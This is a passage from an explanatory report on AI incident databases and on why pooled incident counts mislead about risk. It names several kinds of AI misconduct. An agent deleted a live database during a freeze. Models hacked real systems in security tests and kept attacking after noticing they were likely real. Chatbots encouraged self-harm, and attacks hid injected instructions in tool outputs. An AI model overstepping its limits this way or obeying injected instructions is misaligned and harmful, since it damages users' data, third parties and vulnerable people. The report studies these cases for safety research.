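| Agent acted | The system took the consequential step itself | 380 | 124 |
| AI as target | Someone attacked or exposed the AI system | 69 | 29 |
| Human acted on output | A person relied on what the system produced | 36 | 31 |
| Elicitation only | Someone only drew a response from the system | 2 | 0 |

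It also assigns a disclosure class, which describes how the event came to light.

| Disclosure class | Meaning | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | An observed attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure | A failure that no adversary triggered | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | A reported flaw in a released product | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | A test in which researchers showed what could go wrong | 86 | 3 |

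Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve real harm. This is not the chance that an agent will cause harm, because more than half the records are flaws and demonstrations that almost never hurt anyone. EchoLeak, for example, is in the registry with no documented harm to a customer. If researchers published 200 more harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to 27% (184 ÷ 687) without any agent becoming safer.

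The 92 safety failures expose a gap in testing. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 test cases that combine 17 tools with 62 attacks. Every case hides an attacker's instruction in the information a tool returns, so none covers a failure without an adversary. An agent could pass all 1,054 and still delete a database, as Replit's agent did. InjecAgent was designed to test prompt injection, so this gap matters only if people treat a good score as evidence of general safety. To cover the other failures, testers would have to vary conditions such as workloads, permissions and recovery options without adding an attacker.

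*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogs 199 agent incidents and has a similar pattern. An adversary was involved in 88 of its 89 demonstrated attacks, but the most common harm in the 72 incidents in the wild was data loss, with 32 cases compared with 10 of data disclosure. The two catalogs may share many public sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent samples would be.

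The figure of 92 also combines different types of system, because the registry includes robots and other physical machines that don't use generative AI. Subtracting the registry's subtotals shows that 44 of the 92 safety failures involved non-generative systems that acted on their own, and 43 of those caused real harm. In another 10, the AI didn't take the harmful step itself. That leaves 38 failures in which a generative system acted, 34 of which caused real harm. InjecAgent doesn't cover any of these either, but 38 is a better starting point than 92 for someone who builds coding agents.

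Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. This could have influenced which events they looked for and how they labeled them. They warn repeatedly against using the counts as failure rates. A second person reviewed every label but could see the original ones, so the review doesn't show whether two people working independently would agree. The registry also leaves out deepfakes and software that decides eligibility, so it can't be used to compare agents with either.

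### Autonomy and the mix of records

Pooled figures can mislead even within one type of system. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, the share with real harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. The sources of the records also change between these groups, so the rise alone doesn't show that autonomy makes agents more dangerous.

| Level of autonomy | Records | In the wild or safety failure | With real harm |
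|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Needs approval for important steps | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

Most records about assistants are reported flaws or research demonstrations, while most records about fully autonomous systems come from real attacks and failures. The apparent difference in how often real harm occurred is a composition effect, meaning that it comes from the mix of records counted. Among only the records from the wild and safety failures, real harm occurred in 6 of 7 cases for assistants and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous systems. This removes most of the difference, although seven cases are too few for a firm comparison.

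Kumar and colleagues also calculated what the shares would be if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure classes, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, from least to most autonomous. These figures cover the full catalog of 487 records, including robots and cases where the AI system didn't act, so they can't be treated as corrected versions of the 8% and 54%. Some also depend on groups of only one or two records.

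More autonomy could still make agents riskier, since a system that acts without approval gives people fewer chances to stop a mistake. The registry can't be used to test this because it has no exposure data for any level of autonomy.

### Tracing the cause of an agent failure

Ezell and colleagues propose a way to investigate agent incidents, based on methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error. They divide causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. "Cognitive" here describes a flaw in an agent's behavior, such as overlooking an input, and doesn't imply a human-like mind. The table applies the three categories to the Replit deletion.

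| Kind of cause | What it covers | Possible example at Replit | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training, built-in instructions and scaffolding | The scaffolding ran destructive commands during a freeze | Scaffolding logs, system documentation and a history of changes |
| Contextual factor | The task, tools and information in a particular use | Testing and live data shared one database | User prompts, tool permissions and the state of the database |
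| Cognitive error | Flaws in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent responded to empty query results with destructive commands | The model's reasoning, responses and actions |

The categories overlap, and an incident usually has several causes. Separating the categories is useful mainly because they point to different fixes by different people. Replit could change its scaffolding, a customer could restrict the agent's access, and the model's developer could change the model's training.

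An investigator would ideally have a log of every input to and output from the model and the scaffolding, with times and version numbers. The log should include the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working out what to do. Reasoning traces can help identify all three kinds of cause, but they don't always reflect how a model reached its answer. The investigator also needs to know what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and what errors it returned.

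Most of this evidence is private, and some of it doesn't last. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. Longer storage would help investigators but put users' privacy at greater risk. Even the well-known EchoLeak flaw has been only partly explained in public. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

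Some failures don't come from any single component. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, such as a document search and a language model that writes answers from the results. They took 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymized company reports. Each incident had a documented cause and had either affected users or triggered an alert to on-call staff. Two researchers labeled the incidents and grouped them into 23 failure modes. The most common category, with 38 incidents, was retrieval, in which the system failed to find the right information.

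In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong or degraded output while passing all its automatic checks. People took 4.2 days on average to notice these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a scheduled job changed how a search index represented documents but didn't update the part of the system that processed queries. The search returned irrelevant documents, and for nine days the model wrote fluent answers based on them, until a user complained.

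The study gives good examples of failures between components, but it can't show how common they are because of its selection rules. Paul and Nandy included only systems with at least two interacting components, and only incidents with a known cause. The study also misses failures that nobody noticed, so the true share of silent failures could be higher than 51%. The company reports come from a small number of organizations, and the open-source ones mostly involve two popular toolkits. The two researchers' labels agreed closely, but only after two rounds of resolving differences.

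Full logs can change the diagnosis of an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In July 2026 Anthropic described the incidents it had found so far as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the real internet a simulation in their reasoning traces.

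By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault because they had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In one experiment, researchers restarted a model partway through the incident with clearer signs that it was on the real internet. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed.

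Both explanations can be true. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, but also that its models should behave well when such protections fail. A database editor with only the July account could reasonably have recorded a configuration error and missed the problem with the models. The September account is Anthropic's assessment of its own models, and the company didn't identify a single root cause in training. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently.

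## What do incident databases record about the type of system?

Three public databases collect AI incidents of every kind: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository. The first two have fields for the type of system, but people usually quote their totals without breaking them down by type.

### How the AI Incident Database creates a record

The AI Incident Database relies on the public to send in articles and other documents. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about. Some also set up keyword alerts or use translation software to find incidents in other languages.

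A human editor then checks whether the source describes a specific event that meets the database's definition of an incident. If so, the editor stores the source as a "report" and attaches it to an incident record. A later lawsuit or recall normally becomes another report on the same record, so heavy coverage of one event shouldn't inflate the incident count. Each record has a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters, and names the system's developer, its deployer (whoever put it to use) and the harmed parties.

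Editors record the type of system in a field called "Implicated systems". Atherton and McGregor ask them to enter both a specific product and a general class when the sources support them. For an incident with ChatGPT, the classes would be "large language models" and "chatbots". Editors can use the class "AI agent systems" only if there is evidence that the system carried out consequential actions in several steps, even if the company selling it calls it an "agent".

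The list of preferred terms for this field has separate entries for generated images, video, audio, cloned voices, driving automation and coding assistants, but none for face recognition, credit scoring or recommender systems. Editors can use terms that aren't on the list, but an editor recording harm from a feed could easily enter just "Social media platforms". That would put a ranking failure in the same class as a scam that took place on the platform. The field can also contain things that aren't AI, such as transit systems.

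Many older records are incomplete. New records should have both a product and a class where the evidence allows, but an editor who updates an old record for some other reason doesn't have to add a missing system. Atherton and McGregor list sparse system tags among the problems that audits should fix, though they don't estimate how many records lack them. More detailed labels were rare in 2024, when the database held just over 750 incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* counts 214 records with labels for harms and 188 with labels for technical causes, so each kind was missing from more than 70% of records.

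### How the OECD monitor creates a record

The OECD has automated almost the whole process. OECD documentation describes these steps, in use since November 2024:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. The monitor retrieves groups with tags for AI concepts, such as machine learning, self-driving cars or facial recognition.
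3. A small language model (GPT-4o mini) removes groups that look irrelevant. A larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
4. The models classify each article separately in the same way, and the event takes the most common label.
5. Another model (o3-mini) writes the title, summary and other details from three articles in prominent outlets.
6. The same model compares the new event with the ten most similar records and decides whether to merge it with any of them.

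The monitor keeps adding articles to an event for four days. Later articles are likely to become separate records, so an event that lawsuits and investigations keep in the news for years can be counted more than once. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US incidents in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching records for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

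The OECD also changed its monitor's method in November 2024. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the earlier method, whose broader definition included some events in which a system merely departed from its expected performance. Until the OECD finishes relabeling the older records with the new method, a change in the count across that date could partly reflect the change in method.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has two fields that help identify the type of system, "AI system task" and "Autonomy level", which correspond to the task list and autonomy scale in the OECD's reporting form. Of 16 consecutive records from June 28 and 29, 2026, 15 had a task and 10 had an autonomy level. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the software fills in the task field fairly consistently.

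The labels aren't always accurate, however. One of the 16 records is about a study of child safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The monitor's explanation mentions content recommendation, moderation and controls on who can contact a child, but the record's only task label is "Recognition/object detection". Someone searching by task label for failures of recommender systems would miss it.

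Half of the 16 records were classified as hazards, and several of these looked out of place. Three described projects meant to prevent drownings, natural disasters or forest fires, with no sign that the systems had endangered anyone. Another reported a warning that investment in AI might be a bubble. A bubble could be a serious economic risk, but no AI system had failed or been misused, and the monitor left the task field blank.

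### AIAAIC

The AIAAIC Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risks, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It is now a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Its scope is wider than that of the other two databases, since it could include incidents involving simple programs that follow fixed rules and controversies about systems that haven't clearly hurt anyone.

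Anyone can submit a case, and AIAAIC reviews each one against its user guide. AIAAIC states in *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* that it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where a lack of transparency contributed to a backlash. The interest in transparency may increase the number of classifiers and recommender systems in the database, because outsiders can rarely see how these work.

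Combining the databases is difficult. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) points out that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database differ in structure and level of detail. Even if their fields matched perfectly, the two would still differ in scope, so a case that appears only in AIAAIC may be one that the AI Incident Database's editors would reject.

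### The headline counts

The most widely available figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of AI by Stanford University's HAI institute. The table adds newer totals from Mengesha and colleagues and from the OECD's website.

| Database | Period or date | Count |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 2024 | 233 incidents |
| AI Incident Database | 2025 | 362 incidents |
| AI Incident Database | Total by mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents |
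| OECD monitor | January 2026, the peak month | 435 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Total by mid-2026 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| OECD monitor | Total by the end of June 2026 | About 16,133 incidents and hazards |

The OECD's total is about 11 times the AI Incident Database's, but more than a third of its entries are hazards, and some of the rest are duplicates.

The AI Index presents the annual figures as evidence that incidents "continued to rise", and the increase from 233 to 362 is 55%. It plots one total for each database, with no breakdown by type of system. The three examples that follow the charts all involve generative AI: antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok, romance scams with deepfakes of a Chinese actor, and fake copies of a fabric retailer's website. The totals also include car crashes and wrongful arrests, but a reader could easily assume that the charts show growth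 in generative AI incidents.

The Index warns that the AI Incident Database over-represents English-language news and prominent incidents, and that editors keep adding incidents to past years. It also notes that both databases show a sharp increase in recorded incidents. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be, because the two databases probably draw on many of the same news stories.

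Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that the increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. According to the OECD's website, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This suggests that growth in AI coverage could explain much of the rise. It doesn't mean AI has become safer, since coverage of new products and investments can grow faster than coverage of harm for reasons unrelated to safety.

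### What the counts are made of

The AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, is the best source on what makes up the AI Incident Database's totals. It uses a language model to label every incident in the database by the system's main purpose, the apparent cause, and the kind and severity of harm. The purpose label roughly indicates the type of system.

Incidents with systems that generate images, voices or video have increased sharply since 2022 and now make up around half of all reported incidents. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of intentional incidents rose every year, as did the share that the tracker attributes to humans rather than AI. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also grew as a share of the total. The share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. This category covers systems that can't do their job reliably. MIT reports that about half of the incidents in the whole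 database were intentional and that deepfake video generation is the most common purpose.

These trends are largely the same trend measured in different ways. A single deepfake scam adds to the counts for generated media, intentional harm, human causes and fraud. It also lowers the share of incidents caused by unreliable systems, even if those systems fail as often as before. If such failures had made up 40% of the 233 incidents in 2024 and 30% of the 362 in 2025, their share would have fallen by a quarter, but their number would have risen from about 93 to about 109.

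In the tracker's data, much of the 55% increase appears to come from people using generators that work as designed, so the increase alone doesn't show that AI systems are malfunctioning more often. It is useful information for a bank worried about cloned voices, but of very little use to a company deciding whether to trust a hiring classifier.

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD monitor's records into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and health. Some themes' share of the coverage is growing, while others' is shrinking. As with the tracker, a shrinking share doesn't mean that kind of harm has become less common.

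### How far to trust the labels

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of the tracker, in which a language model read all the reports on an incident, summarized them, identified the harms and chose the categories. In a second request, the model rated the severity of each harm using only a structured list of harms, because commentary in the news reports had led to mistakes. The tool also stored a short justification for every label, which lets a person look for the source of an error.

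In spot checks, the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, and by much more for a few. Mylius described the resulting trends as "illustrative". MIT now reports that the tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. Experts can disagree a lot about incidents, so this doesn't guarantee that the labels are accurate. MIT still advises confirming any pattern with further analysis.

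Some labels are probably more reliable than others. Reporters covering a deepfake nearly always mention that the video was fake, so the finding that generated media accounts for around half of incidents is unlikely to be far wrong. It is much harder to tell from a news story whether a system failed through a lack of robustness, because reporters often don't know how the system worked. The decline in that category's share of incidents is therefore less certain, although a rise in deepfake fraud would lower the share even if every label were correct.

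### Why sudden harms get recorded

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages an event must pass through to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, create a record that survives, and pass that record on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The recording probability is the chance that a harmful event of a given kind passes all six stages.

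Small differences at each stage can compound into a very large one. If 80% of events involving one kind of harm get through each of the six stages, but only 50% of events involving another kind do, about 26% of the first (0.8⁶) and 1.6% of the second (0.5⁶) reach the database. The first kind would then appear almost 17 times as common as the second, even if both happened equally often.

Sudden, dramatic harms are more likely to get through nearly every stage on the way into a database. A fatal crash has an obvious time and place, a victim, and often an official investigation. A slightly biased credit-scoring model leaves no such evidence, and Mengesha and colleagues consider such a case especially unlikely to be recorded if it happens in a country where English isn't widely spoken. The table applies this reasoning to each type of system.

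| System type | More likely to be recorded | More likely to be missed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A wrongful arrest that leads to a lawsuit | Slightly unfair scores across thousands of decisions |
| Recommender system | A death that a family blames on a feed | Gradual changes in opinions or news traffic |
| Generative system | A deepfake of a celebrity | Fake sexual images of private individuals |
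| Chatbot | A shocking reply that spreads online | Bad advice in private conversations |
| Language agent | A deleted database that its owner writes about | Errors that nobody notices or a company keeps private |
| Driving automation | A fatal crash | Minor problems that leave no damage |

Editorial rules can add to the bias. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to treat a study that finds a general pattern, without identifiable events, as an "issue" rather than an incident. The experiment on X's feed would probably count as an issue, although it is much better evidence of an effect than many news stories. The editors have made exceptions for harm to society, including a record about YouTube recommending election fraud videos more often to people who already doubted the result.

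Recommender systems can still appear often when they are newsworthy. They account for three of the eight incidents in the OECD sample from June 2026. Two of those records are about teenagers' deaths. The third covers a study by South Korea's competition regulator, which found that moving expensive products favored by a shopping platform to the top of its rankings increased purchases of them by 34%. The monitor counted this study as an incident even though it had no individual victim.

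Slow harms also fit poorly into a record with a single date. The AI Incident Database has one incident for a case in the Netherlands in which the authorities wrongly accused families of benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Some parents lost custody of their children, and the government eventually resigned. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, nobody knows exactly when the algorithm entered the process, and it is just as hard to tell when the harm ended.

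Incident databases may record only a tiny fraction of chatbot incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 records for 2025 in the AI Incident Database that matched their question about self-harm. Six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were general stories. They roughly estimate that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 4 million US conversations that year. They assume that figures from OpenAI apply to other companies' chatbots, and most of these conversations may not have led to any injury. But even if the estimate is 100 times too high, there would have been 40,000 such conversations.

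The AI Incident Database's count of language-agent incidents includes few early warnings, because the database normally excludes security flaws and demonstrations that haven't harmed anyone. These make up 285 of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, so most of that registry would probably not count as incidents in the AI Incident Database.

Even crashes can be hard to count in the AI Incident Database, because reports on investigations often group accidents without enough detail for an editor to separate them. One record, for example, covers a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

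### The case for a broad collection

The AI Incident Database mixes different kinds of system deliberately, describing its first set of reports as "intentionally broad in nature". Its examples include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that caused a market crash, and a face recognition system that led to a wrongful arrest. The database was meant to help developers avoid repeating known failures, not to measure how common each kind is. A broad collection can also accept incidents involving new kinds of system before anyone has agreed on a category for them. A database built only around the main AI products of 2018 could easily have left out chatbot incidents.

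The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that no law required companies to report incidents, so the database represents only "public incidents" that received press or research coverage. The first set of incidents came largely from an existing list of links and the first three pages of Google results. The database's editors, Atherton and McGregor, warn researchers not to use counts to compare safety without data on exposure, and not to treat a lack of records as evidence of a lack of incidents.

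Researchers can also sort incidents later, because the database's editors keep the full text of each source where they can. Researchers have used topic modeling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they contain, to sort AI Incident Database reports from 1996 to 2024. Mylius built the classification tool partly so that people could apply new categories to old records. The 2025 version needed two requests to a language model per incident, so labeling all 1,460 incidents by system type would take fewer than 3,000 requests and cost fairly little.

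Missing facts are much harder to fix. A news story is usually enough to tell whether an incident involved a chatbot, a deepfake or a self-driving car. But it often doesn't identify the version of the model, how the company had set it up, or how many people were affected, and the developer may not have kept this information.

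## What happens to a risk estimate when unlike systems are counted together?

The number of incidents in a database depends on how much people use AI systems, how often those systems cause harm, and how much of that harm is recorded. Counting systems together when they differ in all three respects can make the risk estimate rise even as every type of system becomes safer.

### The three factors behind a count

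For a single type of system, the number of records a database can expect in a year is:

expected records = recording probability × exposure × harm rate

Suppose people hold 50 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, 2 in every million harm someone, and 1 in 20 of those harms reaches the database. On average, the chatbot causes 100 harms and the database gains 5 records. The pooled count is the sum of these products over all types:

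expected pooled count = Σ (pᵢ × Eᵢ × hᵢ)

Here i stands for a system type, and pᵢ, Eᵢ and hᵢ are its recording probability, exposure and harm rate.

Each factor can change without the others. Exposure grows when a product gains users or existing users rely on it more. The harm rate can fall because of a better model or changes around the model, such as Replit's decision to separate test data from live data. The recording probability rises when journalists take more interest in a technology or a law requires companies to report incidents.

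The recording probability is often the hardest factor to estimate. For ordinary consumer fraud, Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 4.8% of victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If the same were true of deepfake investment scams, there would be about 20 times as many victims as complaints. But the surveys behind that figure date from 2005 to 2017, before these scams existed.

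The AI Incident Database's annual count grew by a factor of 1.55 from 2024 to 2025. Even for a single type of system, very different changes could produce that growth:

| Explanation | Recording probability | Exposure | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use the systems more | Same | × 1.55 | Same |
| The systems become more dangerous | Same | Same | × 1.55 |
| The press covers more of the harm | × 1.55 | Same | Same |
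| The systems become safer but spread quickly | Same | × 3.1 | × 0.5 |

With six types of system, the total depends on 18 unknown quantities, three for each type, so the total alone can't show which factor changed or for which type. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the same three factors in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They expect that, without much more information about use, incident reports will lead people to think AI is becoming more hazardous when it is actually becoming more common. The two papers share several authors, so their agreement isn't independent support, but anyone can check the arithmetic behind the argument.

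### How a pooled rate can rise while every system gets safer

In the following invented example, two types of system, classifiers and language agents, both become safer between the first year and the second.

| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Harms | Chance of recording | Expected records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, classifiers | 90 million | 1 | 90 | 1 in 100 | 0.9 |
| Year 1, agents | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 1 in 10 | 20 |
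| Year 1, total | 100 million | 2.9 | 290 | | 20.9 |
| Year 2, classifiers | 90 million | 0.8 | 72 | 1 in 100 | 0.7 |
| Year 2, agents | 60 million | 12 | 720 | 1 in 10 | 72 |
| Year 2, total | 150 million | 5.3 | 792 | | 72.7 |

The harm rate falls by 20% for classifiers and 40% for agents, but the pooled rate rises by 82%, from 2.9 to 5.3 per million. The number of records rises to about 3.5 times its earlier level. Someone who saw only the totals could easily conclude that AI developers had become careless.

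The pooled rate rises because agents, the more dangerous type, grow from 10% of all use to 40%. This is a composition effect, like the one in the Agent Incident Registry's autonomy figures. One way to remove it is to hold the mix fixed. If agents had stayed at 10% of use, the pooled rate in the second year would have been:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 12 = 1.92 per million

That is about a third lower than 2.9. Epidemiologists make a similar adjustment when they compare death rates between countries with younger and older populations.

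The mix also affects what share of harms gets recorded. Each type's recording probability stays the same, but the overall share rises from 7.2% to 9.2% because a larger part of the harm now comes from agents, whose failures are more visible. A researcher who used the first year's 7.2% to correct the second year's count for underreporting would estimate about 1,009 harms (72.7 ÷ 0.072), when the true number is 792.

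Pooling can also hide a growing danger. Suppose that in the second year the harm rate rises to 1.2 for classifiers and 25 for agents, while classifier use grows to 400 million and agent use stays at 10 million. Both types are now more dangerous, but the pooled rate falls from 2.9 to about 1.8. Missing the increase could do more damage than a false alarm, since nobody would have a reason to investigate a falling rate.

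In the original example, there are 502 more harms in the second year, and people have moved toward a riskier kind of product. The pooled figures reflect both changes, and an insurer that pays for every harm would be right to worry. But the increase is not evidence that the products themselves got worse.

A reversal isn't inevitable, because the pooled rate would have fallen too if the harm rate for agents had fallen below about 6 per million. The example shows that a reversal is possible, but nobody has the exposure data to check whether one has happened for AI as a whole.

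### The choice of unit

The example treats one use of a classifier and one use of an agent as equal amounts of exposure, although a classifier might score a photo in a fraction of a second and an agent might work on a task for hours. If each agent task consists of 20 actions, counting actions instead of tasks would make the agent's measured exposure 20 times as large.

| Harms per million | Year 1 | Year 2 |
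|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, per use | 1 | 0.8 |
| Agents, per action | 1 | 0.6 |
| Pooled | 1 | 0.61 |

The pooled rate now falls by 39% instead of rising by 82%, even though the systems, their users and the harms are the same. The rate for agents falls by 40% with either unit, as long as the number of actions per task stays the same. A pooled rate can rise or fall depending on an arbitrary choice of unit, which is a strong argument for calculating trends within each type.

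### Simpson's paradox and the reference class problem

The reversal in the original example is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a pattern found in every one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* calls the arithmetic unproblematic but notes that such data make practical decisions difficult. *Simpson's Paradox: A Logically Benign, Empirically Treacherous Hydra* traces the reversals to skewed weights, which can be countered by normalizing the data. Holding the mix of classifiers and agents fixed does this. Only the pooled rate shows the paradox. The database count increased because agent use grew sixfold.

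Which figure to use depends on the decision. A company that wants to know whether its safety work succeeded needs the harm rate for its own type of system. A regulator deciding how many investigators to hire needs the number of harms, including those caused by growth in use.

Estimating the risk of a particular system raises a related difficulty. Suppose a bank plans to buy an agent that needs human approval for every payment. The bank could start from the rate for all AI systems (5.3 per million in the example), the rate for agents (12 per million), or the rate for agents that need approval, which nobody may have measured. This is the reference class problem. Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that one event can fall into several classes, and its probability can change with the class. He argues that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability,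 so a more sophisticated theory won't remove it.

The choice of class can have large financial consequences. If an insurer charged every customer for the average of 5.3 harms, classifier owners would pay 6.6 times their expected cost, while agent owners would pay less than half of theirs. Many classifier owners would probably leave, and the insurer would keep the riskier customers.

People can also choose a class that suits them. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* warns that people can manipulate statistical evidence in court when there is no principle for choosing between categories. A company that makes agents would rather quote the rate for all AI, while one that makes classifiers would rather quote the rate for classifiers alone. The essay proposes using methods from model selection, the branch of statistics for choosing between competing models. Under these methods,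 extra categories are generally justified only if they improve predictions enough to outweigh the added complexity.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's simpler rule is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. In the example, this means using the figure for agents instead of the one for all AI. For real systems, reliable statistics for any narrow class are hard to find.

### A framework for separating the factors

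Mengesha and colleagues propose using public information to estimate exposure and harm separately. An analyst first writes a monitoring question with four parts, known as SORT. The table shows the parts of their question about driverless vehicles.

| Part | Meaning | Driverless-vehicle question |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what the question covers | Vehicles that can drive themselves, at least in some conditions |
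| Opportunity | What creates the chance of harm | Each million miles on US public roads |
| Risk event | The harm to count | An incident with injury or property damage |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year |

The question can cover much less than a whole type of system. Someone worried about children could ask only about teenagers who use companion chatbots. Being able to narrow the question is useful because many kinds of harm involve only some of a system's users, but it also gives analysts more freedom to choose a convenient reference class.

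The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available:

- Tier 1: direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports.
- Tier 2: an estimate that combines several partial sources.
- Tier 3: a plausible range from experts.
- Tier 4: no estimate, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

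Incident databases mainly provide a minimum count of harms, since the true number can't be lower than the number recorded. A risk rate is only as reliable as the weaker of its two estimates, harms and exposure, so excellent crash data can't make up for a poor guess about mileage.

The last step compares how fast harm and exposure grew. If harm grew more slowly, the harm rate fell. The two trends together give one of four categories:

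| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

A question is "unclassifiable" if the analyst can't establish one of the trends. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method can also give a probability for each category. The analyst assigns every estimate an uncertainty factor. For example, a factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means a 95% chance that the true value is between 2 million and 8 million. A computer draws random values from these ranges many times and records which category each draw falls into. A draw counts as unclassifiable if either trend is within about 5% of flat, and an adjustment moves more weight to that category when the direction of either trend is in doubt.

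Comparing two periods can cancel out the effect of incomplete recording. If a database records 5% of a certain kind of harm in both years, the records grow at the same rate as the harm. Growth in a pooled count may not match growth in the harm, even if each type's recording probability is constant, as the change from 7.2% to 9.2% in the invented example shows.

Total harm can rise in a period labelled "mitigating". In the invented example, the second year would be "mitigating" for agents, although the harms they cause rise from 200 to 720. The method also compares only two totals, so it can't detect a sharp rise and fall within one period.

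The table shows three of the cases that Mengesha and colleagues worked through, all comparing 2024 with 2025.

| Case | Harm | Exposure | Harm rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless-vehicle crashes | 537 to 1,021 | About 57 million to 187 million miles | About 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles | Mitigating (91%) |
| Harmful chatbot replies about self-harm | About 2.4 million to 4 million conversations | About 4 million to 12 million relevant conversations | About 60% to 33% | Mitigating (59%) |
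| Wrongful arrests after false face matches | Unknown | Probably rising | Unknown | Unclassifiable |

### Driverless vehicles

The crash counts are the strongest evidence in the three cases, because US law requires companies to report crashes. The counts nearly doubled while the estimated mileage more than tripled, so the estimated number of crashes per mile fell.

The mileage figures are weaker. An industry association publishes running totals, but the latest ended in May 2025. For the rest of that year, Mengesha and colleagues used milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, to estimate that it had driven 170 million miles in total by December. They then guessed Waymo's share of the industry's mileage by averaging two figures. One source implied 49%. The other figure, 68%, was Waymo's share of crash reports, which is a good guide to mileage only if Waymo reports about as many crashes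 per mile as everyone else. The average gave a total of about 300 million miles for the industry, which is roughly consistent with a 2026 figure of 360 million in Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills*.

Using either share alone changes the result considerably. With a 49% share, the industry drove about 234 million miles in 2025 and had 4.4 crashes per million miles. With a 68% share, it drove about 137 million miles and had 7.5 crashes per million. Both rates are below the 2024 rate of 9.4, so the estimate falls from 2024 to 2025 with either share.

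The two crash counts also aren't fully comparable. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, narrowed its reporting rules from June 16, 2025, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which removed some minor crashes and duplicate reports from the count. The new rules would have had to remove about 42% of the 2025 total to cancel out the whole improvement, which seems unlikely because they applied for only about half the year. If Waymo's share was really 68%, however, removing about 21% would be enough. The 91% probability looks somewhat too high, since it depends on both crash counts probably being accurate to within about 10%.

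### Chatbots and self-harm

The chatbot estimate depends on many more assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues began with the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, and used web traffic to estimate how many people in the US use any chatbot. They then applied a figure from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They also used the same source's test results for different models to put the rate of undesired responses at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

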